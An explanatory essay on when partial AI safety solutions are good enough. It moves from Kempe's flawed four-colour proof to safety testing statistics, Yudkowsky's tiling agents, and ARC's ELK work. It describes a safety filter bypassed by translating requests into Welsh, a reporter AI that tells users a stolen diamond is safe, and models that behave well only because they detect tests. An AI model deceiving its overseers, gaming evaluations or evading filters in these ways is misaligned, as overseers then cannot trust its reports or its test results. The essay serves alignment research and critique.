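# Incomplete and Flawed Solutions in AI Safety: How Researchers Decide What Is Good Enough

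## What separates an incomplete solution from a flawed one?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, through both technical work and the practices of the organisations that build them. Alignment is the part of AI safety that involves getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The term refers to what a system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. A travel assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date has made an ordinary mistake. If it books a more expensive flight because its training rewarded commissions, it is misaligned, even if it completes the booking correctly.

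Nobody has a method that aligns every AI system in every situation, and researchers do not agree on what such a method would have to achieve. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents (systems far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task), can safely draw on their main beneficial abilities, and have not lost control to rogue AI. He does not require, as others do, that safety extend to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, that it last forever, or that it let careful developers keep pace with reckless ones. He uses "handling" for the case where people build such agents and keep control but can safely use them only for limited work such as mathematical research. The same method could therefore be a full solution by Carlsmith's definition and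 a partial one by somebody else's.

Researchers and companies choose among partial solutions, but they have no agreed terms for distinguishing the useful ones from the dangerous ones. Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page on a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment, encourages newcomers to criticise existing proposals, since a critic starts from the probably true premise that a proposal is "broken or incomplete". Being broken is quite different from being incomplete, so this section defines them separately. These are working definitions, not standard terms in the field.

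The *claimed scope* of a proposal is the set of situations in which its backers say it works. An *incomplete solution* works throughout that scope but leaves a stated part of the problem unsolved. A *flawed solution* fails somewhere within its claimed scope. A flaw is *visible* if someone can point it out, by argument or test, before anyone relies on the system.

How visible a proposal's flaws are depends partly on how clearly its backers state it. Arbital advises stating an idea so crisply that, if it is wrong, someone else could show that today rather than waiting twenty years to see what happens. A vague proposal may have no visible flaws because it has no definite consequences to check, so their absence hardly counts in its favour.

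Under these definitions, a proposal's backers can avoid the charge of a flaw by narrowing the claimed scope until it covers almost nothing. A developer who says only that a safeguard worked on the 500 prompts in the test set will rarely be wrong, but such a narrow claim is rarely useful. A proposal therefore has to cover enough of the problem to be worth having, as well as being free of flaws.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

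The history of mathematics offers an unusually clear example, because mathematicians can say exactly what a proof covers and where it fails. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. He asked whether four would be enough for every map. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister trained in mathematics, published a proof that they would.

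Kempe first showed that every map contains at least one country with five neighbours or fewer. His method was to remove that country, colour the remaining map with four colours, and put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for it. The difficult case is when the neighbours use all four.

Suppose the gap's four neighbours are, in order, red, blue, green and yellow. Kempe looked at the chain of red and green countries that starts from the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, he could swap red and green all along it, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the gap. If the chain reaches the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so he could swap blue and yellow on one side of the chain instead, which frees blue or yellow. This step is sound, and mathematicians still call such chains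 Kempe chains.

When a country has five neighbours and there are only four colours, at least two of the neighbours must share a colour. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, works through the case where Kempe's proof fails, in which two of the neighbours are blue. To remove both blues, Kempe swapped blue with green in the region around one and blue with yellow in the region around the other. Each swap works by itself, but the two regions can touch. If a green country in the first region borders a yellow country in the second, both turn blue, so two neighbouring countries end up the same colour.

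Nobody noticed the error in Kempe's proof for eleven years. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, an article in an online history of mathematics, the mathematician Story read the paper before publication and simplified it, and Kempe later published two improved versions. Sipka suggests that the error survived because the paper is nearly all prose, which makes the steps hard to check, and because none of its sixteen diagrams shows the argument applied to a complicated map. The diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate Kempe's definitions. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which the double swap fails. He described his aim as "rather destructive than constructive". Kempe himself told the London Mathematical Society about the mistake and admitted that he could not fix it.

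Heawood also used the sound part of Kempe's flawed proof to solve a weaker problem completely. He proved that five colours are enough for every map. The proof works because, with five colours available, a country with five neighbours needs only the kind of single swap that Kempe had got right. In 1922 Philip Franklin kept the limit of four colours and proved that they are enough for maps with up to 25 countries. His theorem is an incomplete solution of the original problem, since it is correct for every map it covers and openly leaves larger maps unsolved.

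Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, later wrote that Kempe's proof had "turned out not to be complete". By the definitions above, his proof was flawed rather than incomplete, because he claimed it covered every map.

Heawood's example refuted Kempe's method but left open his conclusion that four colours are enough for any map. That conclusion later turned out to be true, so four colours are enough for Heawood's map too. Similarly, finding a flaw in the argument that an AI system is safe removes a reason for confidence, but doesn't show that the system will do harm. Anyone who still wants to rely on the system needs a different reason.

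### An English-only filter

Suppose a company builds a filter to stop its chatbot from helping people make weapons. The engineers develop and test it in English, where it works, but a tester then translates a blocked request into Welsh and the filter lets it through. The same filter is an incomplete solution if the company offered it for English, with Welsh left as an open problem, and a flawed one if the company offered it for every language. The flaw was also visible, since any Welsh speaker could have found it before release.

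An English-only filter is not sufficient for a public chatbot, even if it is honestly labeled, because users can write in Welsh, which the filter does not cover. The company can use the label to work out which further protection it needs.

Short of scrapping the filter, the company can respond to the Welsh result in three ways:

- It can repair the proposal, by training the filter on more languages and testing it again.
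- It can narrow the claim, by offering the filter for English only and, say, having the chatbot decline requests in other languages.
- It can lower the standard, by continuing to offer the filter for every language while deciding that some failures in Welsh are acceptable.

Repair is the most attractive response and often the hardest. Kempe tried it, but neither of his improved versions removed the error. A repaired filter may also have new flaws, so it has to be tested from the start again. Heawood narrowed the claim instead. Doing that with the filter has a drawback too, because the Welsh speakers lose their chatbot.

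Kempe would have been lowering the standard if he had called the theorem proved because maps that defeat his method are rare. Mathematicians do not allow this, but engineers sometimes do, and this can be reasonable if the requirement was stricter than the danger justified. Even then, the failure remains, and anyone who later reads that the solution met the standard will not learn about it. Researchers who study accidents use the term "normalisation of deviance" for repeatedly making the same concession because no disaster has followed yet.

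### Accepting a result and relying on it

The error in Kempe's proof seems to have hurt nobody. Mapmakers had no use for the theorem. Sipka mentions that Kenneth May sampled atlases at the Library of Congress in the early 1960s and found very few maps that used only four colours. Mathematicians had accepted the proof as research, and no one's safety depended on it.

With AI, the decision to accept a result as research differs more sharply from the decision to rely on it. Accepting a result means judging that other people can learn from it or build on it, while relying on it means training or releasing a system whose safety depends on the result being right. A person can consistently accept a result but refuse to rely on it. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, the writer would not bet on any current alignment proposal, yet thinks the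 field is making progress. The essay compares this to Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which at first predicted observations less well than the Ptolemaic system it eventually replaced. Kempe's failed proof of the four colour theorem is an equally good example, because it contained most of the basic ideas that Appel and Haken needed.

People who confuse whether an idea is promising with whether it is ready to deploy make opposite mistakes. Some dismiss a promising idea because no company could safely use it yet. Others treat a well-received paper as approval to deploy its method, although the reviewers may have asked only whether the work was new and interesting.

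*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes keeping the decisions apart by setting the burden of proof according to how a claim is used. In exploratory work, authors would label their conjectures, record their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. To claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure, they would also need an independent replication or a hostile test, and a report from a red team (people whose job is to make the system fail). A claim used to justify deployment would have to satisfy all eight principles of Navaie's code. One of these requires authors to say what their result does not imply, when others may rely on it, and what should make them reconsider.

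The code is not binding so far, and current practice looks some way short of it. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for a pilot study. Nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. This evidence is suggestive but thin, since a single reader checked only ten papers. Given Navaie's margin of error, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28 per cent. A list of limitations shows readers where a solution is incomplete, but it is much less likely to reveal that the solution is flawed, because authors can only list the failures they know about.

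### Why safety claims are harder to establish

The burden rises with reliance because relying on a system usually requires a different sort of claim. One well-run demonstration mostly establishes a capability claim, which is that a system can do something. A safety claim is that the system will not do something anywhere in the claimed scope, and no single demonstration comes close to establishing that. Navaie describes this as the difference between showing that a behaviour is present and showing that it is absent. On this view, a score of 99.9 per cent matters less than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed, because the safety claim was supposed to rule those cases out.

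A filter can pass thousands of tests and still miss many harmful requests in use. If the weapons filter misses a fraction *p* of harmful requests, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a miss, the engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the filter misses fewer than about one harmful request in a thousand. If a million such requests arrive in a year, it could still miss nearly a thousand of them. Aviation regulators set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, an aircraft maker would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Navaie uses the aviation target only as an analogy, because alignment researchers lack the accident statistics, stable systems and list of failure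 modes needed to make such a number meaningful.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, since it assumes that the tests resemble real use. People who want to get past a filter will look for whatever the testers left out. An advanced model might also behave well because it has detected a test, in which case a pass is misleading. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which evaluated 24 models in 904 scenarios, including many where behaving well has a downside, warns that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in deployment. It cites evidence that models succeed less often at realistic tasks than standard tests would suggest. That evidence concerns capability, so it bears on safety only indirectly. But if tests are a poor guide to what systems can do, they are probably not a much better guide to what systems will refrain from doing.

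Showing that a model solves every algebra problem correctly would be just as hard as showing that it is always safe, because a single exception defeats a claim about every case, as Heawood's map defeated Kempe's proof. Mathematicians eventually proved the claim about every map, because maps obey exact definitions and Appel and Haken could reduce the problem to around 1,500 arrangements for a computer to check. Nobody has a comparable list of what people might type into a chatbot. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe in all circumstances. Developers who want to release one therefore have to argue for something weaker. They usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They also have to decide how much risk to accept once all their safeguards are in place.

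## Why did early AI safety researchers reject designs with a fair chance of working?

Few early AI safety researchers believed in perfect safety, but the most influential of them refused to build a system just because it might well be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the leading researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small American charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and his colleagues worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They called an AGI "Friendly" if its goals were good for humanity, and they wanted a theory of how to build a Friendly AGI before anybody built one that wasn't.

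### Yudkowsky gives up his own designs

Yudkowsky was once much more relaxed about the risk. In a 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls working out in late 2002 what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done. He concluded that, as far as the designs were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He took no comfort in never having written the code, because he had fully intended to write it.

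Eliezer Yudkowsky at first assumed that if humanity survived long enough to build machines smarter than itself, those machines would be too intelligent to go wrong. By 2001 he saw that somebody had to design an AI's goals deliberately, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he described the features he thought would make one benevolent. He still meant to go ahead despite the risk of a fundamental mistake, and had prepared careful arguments for tolerating it. He realized only in 2002 that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't reduce the risk.

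He came to think he could make those arguments only because he knew so little. Someone who cannot say how a design would fail also doesn't know how much harm the failure would do. He heard the same reasoning from other would-be AGI builders. When he told them a proposal would end in disaster, they replied that they didn't know it couldn't work, and asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

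Yudkowsky decided that only one rule could have saved his earlier self: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He wrote that people can find clever reasons to step where there may be a landmine, but that those reasons sound less clever to someone who has seen the explosion.

Under this rule, failing to find a flaw in a design is not enough reason to build it. The rule is demanding, and it ignores the risk of waiting. Waiting is safe only if no other danger is approaching. Yudkowsky's story is also a weak test of the rule, because he is the only witness, he wrote six years afterwards, and nobody built the 1997 designs to see what they would do.

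To follow the rule, a researcher has to be able to say "I'm not ready", and Yudkowsky thought that people in the field lost status by saying it. Other researchers and the public were interested in projects with code and programmers. A researcher without code could get a little credit for being ready to write some once funded, but one who admitted to not knowing how to build AGI could expect to be asked why they were at the conference. People would respect a researcher who claimed to know how, or one who had settled for something narrower, but they had no category for one who intended to build AGI and was still trying to find out how.

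If colleagues give researchers no credit for admitting that a solution is incomplete, researchers have a reason to present unfinished work as finished, which turns an incomplete solution into a flawed one.

### Is a 40 per cent chance better than nothing?

Some sympathetic critics thought the institute had become too strict. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (January 2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala described the plan as developing a perfect theory and then using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built any AGI. They expected the first AGI to look more like OpenCog, a project that combined many techniques in one messy system. So they wanted work on "heuristic" safety measures, which would be imperfect but might help with such systems. Their examples included mechanisms for avoiding undesirable behaviour and tools for confining an AI before it became too powerful to confine.

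Fox and Sotala supported this with a comparison. Suppose researchers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a theory that gives complete safety, while a heuristic strategy has a 40 per cent chance of giving 40 per cent safety. If the percentages can simply be multiplied, the theory gives a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome and the heuristics give 16 per cent. With the same 40 per cent chance of success, the heuristics remain the better option as long as they give more than 25 per cent safety. Fox and Sotala did not want the institute to abandon its theory, and they suggested developing both in parallel.

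Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he did not believe the 40 per cent figure. He had met many people who thought their ideas might have a 40 per cent chance of working, and he put the true chance at zero. He blamed the standard they had set themselves, because a person content with 40 per cent stops once the design seems to have a reasonable chance. He thought only someone holding out for a higher standard would think the problem through in the much greater detail needed to discover that the design had no chance.

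His point is a good one when the estimate isn't based on data. A doctor who says that a drug works for 40 per cent of patients has usually counted them, but an engineer who gives an untried AGI design a 40 per cent chance has no such count and may only mean that it could work and could fail. Closer study might change that estimate a lot in either direction. Fox and Sotala made a similar complaint about the institute's confidence that heuristic designs would fail, remarking that an intuitive "99%" really means "70%", but their own 40 per cent was just as intuitive.

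Yudkowsky's claim that only a designer with a high standard will find the flaw was less convincing. Kempe was attempting a mathematical proof, which is as high a standard as anyone has, and he still missed an error that Heawood later found. A designer with a lower standard and a hostile critic may do better than a perfectionist working alone. Yudkowsky's figure of zero was also hard to check. He said he had an analysis showing why certain steps were necessary, but a reader had to ask whether it was public.

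He did argue for incomplete solutions, advising people who liked add-on safety measures to isolate a subproblem, solve it, and know that they had solved it. But he rejected designs that were supposed to cover the whole problem and might, for all their inventors knew, fail anywhere in it. He also thought that researchers build skill only by working on pieces they can show to be right.

### Small risks over a billion changes

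Yudkowsky had a more technical reason for treating a 60 per cent chance of doom as near certainty. He expected an AGI to improve itself by rewriting its own code, perhaps a billion times, and any rewrite might corrupt its goals. If each rewrite independently has the same chance *p* of corrupting them, the chance that at least one of *n* rewrites does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of failure per change | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 changes | Chance of at least one failure in 1 billion changes |
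|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion (10^−12) | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion (10^−9) | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1 in a million (10^−6) | 0.1% | almost 100% |

If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of any failure over a thousand changes is only about one in a thousand. A billion changes would produce a thousand failures on average, so the chance of avoiding them all is practically nil.

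To keep the total risk over a billion changes below 1 per cent, *p* has to be below about one in 100 billion. Testing cannot realistically establish a probability that low, because engineers would need about 300 billion tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident, by the same calculation as for the weapons filter.

Yudkowsky therefore looked to mathematical proof. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. When he introduced the paper, Yudkowsky argued that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe. A proof is as strong as its axioms, the assumptions it starts from. If the axioms are true, the risk does not build up with each step.

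Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that risk would not build up as an AI repeatedly changed itself, and he denied that he was looking for absolute safety. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the axioms are wrong, and a computer checks every later step without error. The total risk is then at most 10 per cent, whether the AI changes itself once or a billion times.

The method had a problem even in theory. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves itself is true, so the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms. It could approve one that reasons from weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found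 technical ways around this obstacle in some settings. They said in their abstract that they had not settled how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide, which makes their paper a clear example of an incomplete solution.

### Related errors and repairs

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one commenter in the 2013 thread argued that they would not be. On this view, a design either has a flaw that keeps spoiling changes or has none, so ten clean changes are some evidence that it is sound. If a design has a 30 per cent chance of containing a flaw that ruins one change in a million, and otherwise has none, the risk of at least one ruined change in a billion is about 30 per cent, whereas it would be almost 100 per cent if errors were independent.

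Yudkowsky could reply that every heuristic design contains such a flaw. He would then have to defend that claim about designs, and multiplying by a billion does not support it. Early changes provide some evidence about the claim, but only for large flaws, because ten changes without a failure reveal almost nothing about a fault that occurs once in a million changes.

The risk per change might also fall as the AI gets better at checking its own work. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with each change, the total stays below 2 per cent however many changes the AI makes. The same commenter feared that a designer might instead let the AI accept a constant risk of one in ten billion per change to save computing power. The total risk would then be about 10 per cent over a billion changes, and failure would be nearly certain over 100 billion.

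Another commenter asked why nobody would repair the fault in a later version of the design, perhaps the fourth or the tenth. Somebody would in most engineering, but a third reader answered that when an AI is rewriting itself, the fault may lie in the code that decides which changes to make, and the AI could then mistake a bug for an improvement. Damage to its goals is especially hard for the AI to repair. If its reasoning gets worse, it may notice that its plans fail. If its goals change, it may be as capable as ever and see nothing to repair, because it would be judging itself by the new goals.

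People could check each change from outside, but to cut a risk from one in a million to one in 100 billion, they would have to catch all but one in 100,000 bad changes.

In the discussion of the tiling paper, a critic objected that Yudkowsky underrated statistics, because experimenters can become extremely confident about an average without an extreme number of samples. The critic was right about averages. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01, with a chance of error below 10^−100. But Yudkowsky wanted to rule out rare catastrophes, and an estimate with that margin can miss a catastrophe that happens in one case out of 200.

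How much this matters depends on how fast the AI improves. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself too quickly for people to step in. Fox and Sotala accepted that if a hard takeoff were certain, working on pure theory could be right even with a low chance of success, but they did not think anyone knew that it was certain. With a slower takeoff, people might be able to test early AGIs and even get their help with the theory.

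### Proofs can fail too

The year before, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky had questioned whether a finished theory would deserve the trust that the institute meant to place in it. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI, had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AGI on. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the number, so it deserves the same suspicion as the 40 per cent.

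He borrowed a good comparison from a comment by Wei Dai. Cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure and later learn that the proof, or their formal definition of "secure", was wrong. Kempe's error was in the proof. A bad definition can be harder to notice, because every step of the proof may be correct. For instance, a cryptographer might prove that nobody can recover a key from the encrypted messages, but a thief could still recover it by measuring how long the computer takes to reply.

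Karnofsky suggested that an AGI's designers might also express their values correctly and find that the values themselves lead to catastrophe. Or the AGI might have a mistaken picture of the world that nobody notices until the AGI has made large changes.

A cryptography research assistant in the 2013 thread knew of a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. The assistant still sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that no professional cryptographer promises perfect security. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's aims, but it doesn't settle how much to rely on a proof that nobody has tested in practice.

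Karnofsky's deeper complaint was the lack of feedback. He thought that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results, and that the institute proposed to stake everything on a theory it had never tested. He preferred "tool" AI, which would work out the best option and show it to a person without acting on it, as Google Maps shows a route. People could use such tools to safely test a set of goals before giving those goals to a system that acts.

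Yudkowsky could answer that an experiment with a powerful enough system might leave nobody able to run another. The two positions are closest if there is a period when AI systems are capable enough for experiments to be informative but still weak enough for people to survive mistakes. Fox and Sotala thought nobody could know whether there would be such a period.

They also argued that because proofs are fallible, even the institute would need heuristic safeguards. Programmers would have to make compromises when turning a theory into a working AGI, so the AGI itself would not be provably Friendly. Someone at the institute agreed that complete proofs of Friendliness were impossible and said that several layers of safety would be necessary.

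### What if a rival finishes first?

A careful project may finish too late. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, addressed by another reader as Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind), expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness before building was therefore unlikely to be first. The commenter also suspected that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things.

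The other reader answered that arriving sooner is pointless unless the plan leads somewhere good. That settles what the careful project should do with its own AGI, but not what to do about a rival who will build an unsafe one regardless. If the rival would use an easy safeguard but would not wait for a theory, the safeguard may do more good than the theory. Fox and Sotala gave this as one of their main reasons for working on heuristic measures.

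Karnofsky doubted that someone racing for power would use the institute's theory, since it would greatly slow the project. He thought security measures to stop people from launching unsafe AGIs would be more relevant. His reasoning also poses a problem for Fox and Sotala, because a builder in a hurry may skip even easy safeguards if they cause any delay.

Even in discussions of MIRI's own strategy, people recognized that AGI might be built before a theory was ready. One participant in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) thought the quickest way to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms. The participant added that nobody who put safety first would choose to build it that way.

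### Does the argument apply to systems trained today?

The participant was right at least about the direction of the field. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, which developers train by making a very long series of small adjustments to the numbers inside them. Yudkowsky's formula fits ordinary training badly, even with the number of adjustments as *n*, because a failure in the formula is permanent. A training program calculates each adjustment from the model's current errors, so it tends to undo earlier bad adjustments. Developers also save copies of the model during training and can return to an earlier one if they notice a problem.

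These corrections work only for faults that affect the training score or that somebody notices. If developers reward the wrong behaviour, the adjustments will tend to push the model towards it throughout training. The errors are then far from independent, so the model can go wrong without a rare accident.

Yudkowsky's remedy is harder to apply to neural networks than his warning. He proposed something like proof for changes to the code that represents an AI's goals, relying on the predictability of a computer chip. A neural network has no separate, readable code for its goals, so it is unclear what the proof would be about.

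His calculation is more realistic if AI systems do much of the designing, training and checking of their successors. There would be far fewer than a billion generations, but each would involve a much larger change. If every generation had an independent 1 per cent chance of acquiring a dangerous goal that nobody caught, the total risk would be about 10 per cent after ten generations and 63 per cent after a hundred. The 1 per cent is only an illustration. To estimate the real figure, developers would need tests that a model with altered goals could not pass, even though a capable model might have good reason to try to pass them.

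## How do researchers look for flaws before anything is built?

Developers cannot test an AI system before it exists, but they can argue about how a proposed training method would go wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, turned this kind of argument into a game. The game takes few resources to play, and a critic can win without showing that the failure they describe is likely.

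### The builder and the breaker

In ARC's game, a builder proposes a way of training an AI system and a breaker tries to describe a case where it fails. One researcher can play both parts. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the world could be, including how the AI works inside.
3. The builder says what the AI ought to learn in that case.
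4. The breaker describes something worse that the AI could learn instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is impossible, or that the training would produce the right result after all.

If the builder's argument holds up, the breaker has to find another case. Otherwise the builder has to repair the strategy or drop it. ARC hoped to end up with either a strategy that nobody could break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or a case that broke every strategy anyone could think of.

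Christiano explained the standard behind the game in *My research methodology*. He was looking for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of the AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. The method also has to be competitive, meaning it costs little more than training the same AI without the protection. A single plausible story is enough for him to reject a method, even if the events in it are unlikely. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how he decides that a story is good enough, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he admitted is "a pretty low bar".

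Some failure stories are still too implausible to count. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. He discarded the story when he noticed that the AI's own computer is part of the world, so the AI would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. But he could revise the story to give the AI a simpler model of the world that was still foreign to people, and the original problem came back.

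He is this strict mainly because a method may work on AI systems about as clever as people and fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. A method that depends on people outwitting the AI could easily fail this way. He also thinks the strict standard can make research faster. Working out how a neural network will behave in general is hard, but in an afternoon a researcher can often think of one way a method could fail, and then move on to the next.

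Christiano does not expect to get the something-like-a-proof that Yudkowsky wanted before going ahead. At best, he hopes for a convincing argument, some years in which people try and fail to break the method, and then a lot of practical work in which experiments could still reveal unforeseen failures. He put the chance of finding a method that passes at 25 to 50 per cent. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experimental work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and experimental work at the same time.

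### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) played the game on a problem they considered central to alignment. An AI may know things that its users cannot check, and the users want to train it to tell them what it knows. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner needs an AI to run it. The AI's main component is a predictor, which uses the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People rate these predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos with good ratings.

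An action that replaces the diamond with a fake, or puts a picture in front of the camera, also leads to a good video. The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but did not want to rely on it, because a good enough planner might fool all the cameras, and the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system.

The predictor can foresee that the camera will show a diamond after the theft only if its calculations somehow include the tampering. In that sense, it has information about the theft. The natural fix is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The developers train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in hard cases.

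The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to be either of two things. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

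In the simple cases, people know what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. But when a theft leaves no trace on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Any mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong because a thief fooled them. The direct translator would match 990 of the labels, while the human simulator would make the same ten mistakes and match all 1,000, so training would favour the human simulator.

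Christiano and colleagues require a counterexample to be clear-cut so that the breaker cannot win with trick questions. The AI has to understand the question and give a plainly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. The breaker does not have to show that real neural networks work the way the example assumes. Their example assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A real neural network would be much messier, but they saw no reason why an honest reporter should fail in the simpler case.

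### Three repairs and what breaks them

The builder's first fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training and is penalized.

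The breaker answers with a better imitator, which checks for all hundred weaknesses. It spots everything a human operator could have planned, so it does as well in training as the direct translator. But if the vault's AI later corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows, the imitator won't check for that and will report that the diamond is safe.

If people don't know enough about transistors, the builder can have AI assistants teach them. Several proposals aim to make such assistants trustworthy, for instance by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that all of these proposals work. The operator could then use what they learn to plan subtler thefts and label them correctly.

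This repair fails because teaching people what the predictor knows could, for some subjects, take far more computing than training the predictor did. The predictor learned by gradient descent, the usual method of small training adjustments, while people learn from experiments and explanations, even when machines help them. An AI that explains why a protein folds as it does may take much more computing to train than one that only predicts the shape. When the computing budget runs out, the predictor may still know things that people do not, and the reporter can imitate the best-informed human that budget could produce.

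The counterexample depends on the requirement that the method be competitive. A developer willing to spend many times more on teaching people could avoid the counterexample. Christiano and colleagues keep the requirement because they expect someone to use unsafe methods if safe ones are much more expensive.

The third repair, *imitative generalization*, skips the slow process of learning. A computer searches directly for the change to people's understanding of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People then adopt that change, which would give them the knowledge the predictor uses.

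The breaker's case this time is an *ontology mismatch*, in which the AI and the people divide the world into different concepts. The best predictive model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the computer code that runs our universe. The code would predict everything the camera shows, but somebody would still have to work out which part of it was the diamond. People might eventually manage that, but they would again be looking for a translation without knowing whether they had found the right one.

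Since better data had not been enough, Christiano and colleagues tried training penalties that depend on how the reporter works as well as on what it answers. One penalized complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a sort of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and the model of human reasoning does not. If the predictor is big enough, the honest translator is more complex than the human simulator and receives the larger penalty.

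Penalizing slow calculation did better, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own. The breaker could describe situations where this advantage disappears, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever choice of training data that would preserve it.

### The 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample ARC had already published, so that refuting it would require a new one. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising idea.

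*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that judges considered 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The contest drew 197 proposals in all, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

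Sam Marks won a prize for the idea that an honest reporter should not change its answer abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, with a film of the diamond playing on it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. On the tenth attempt, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator reports a theft every time. A human simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe, although the tenth attempt is almost identical to the ninth. Developers could penalise a reporter for jumps like that.

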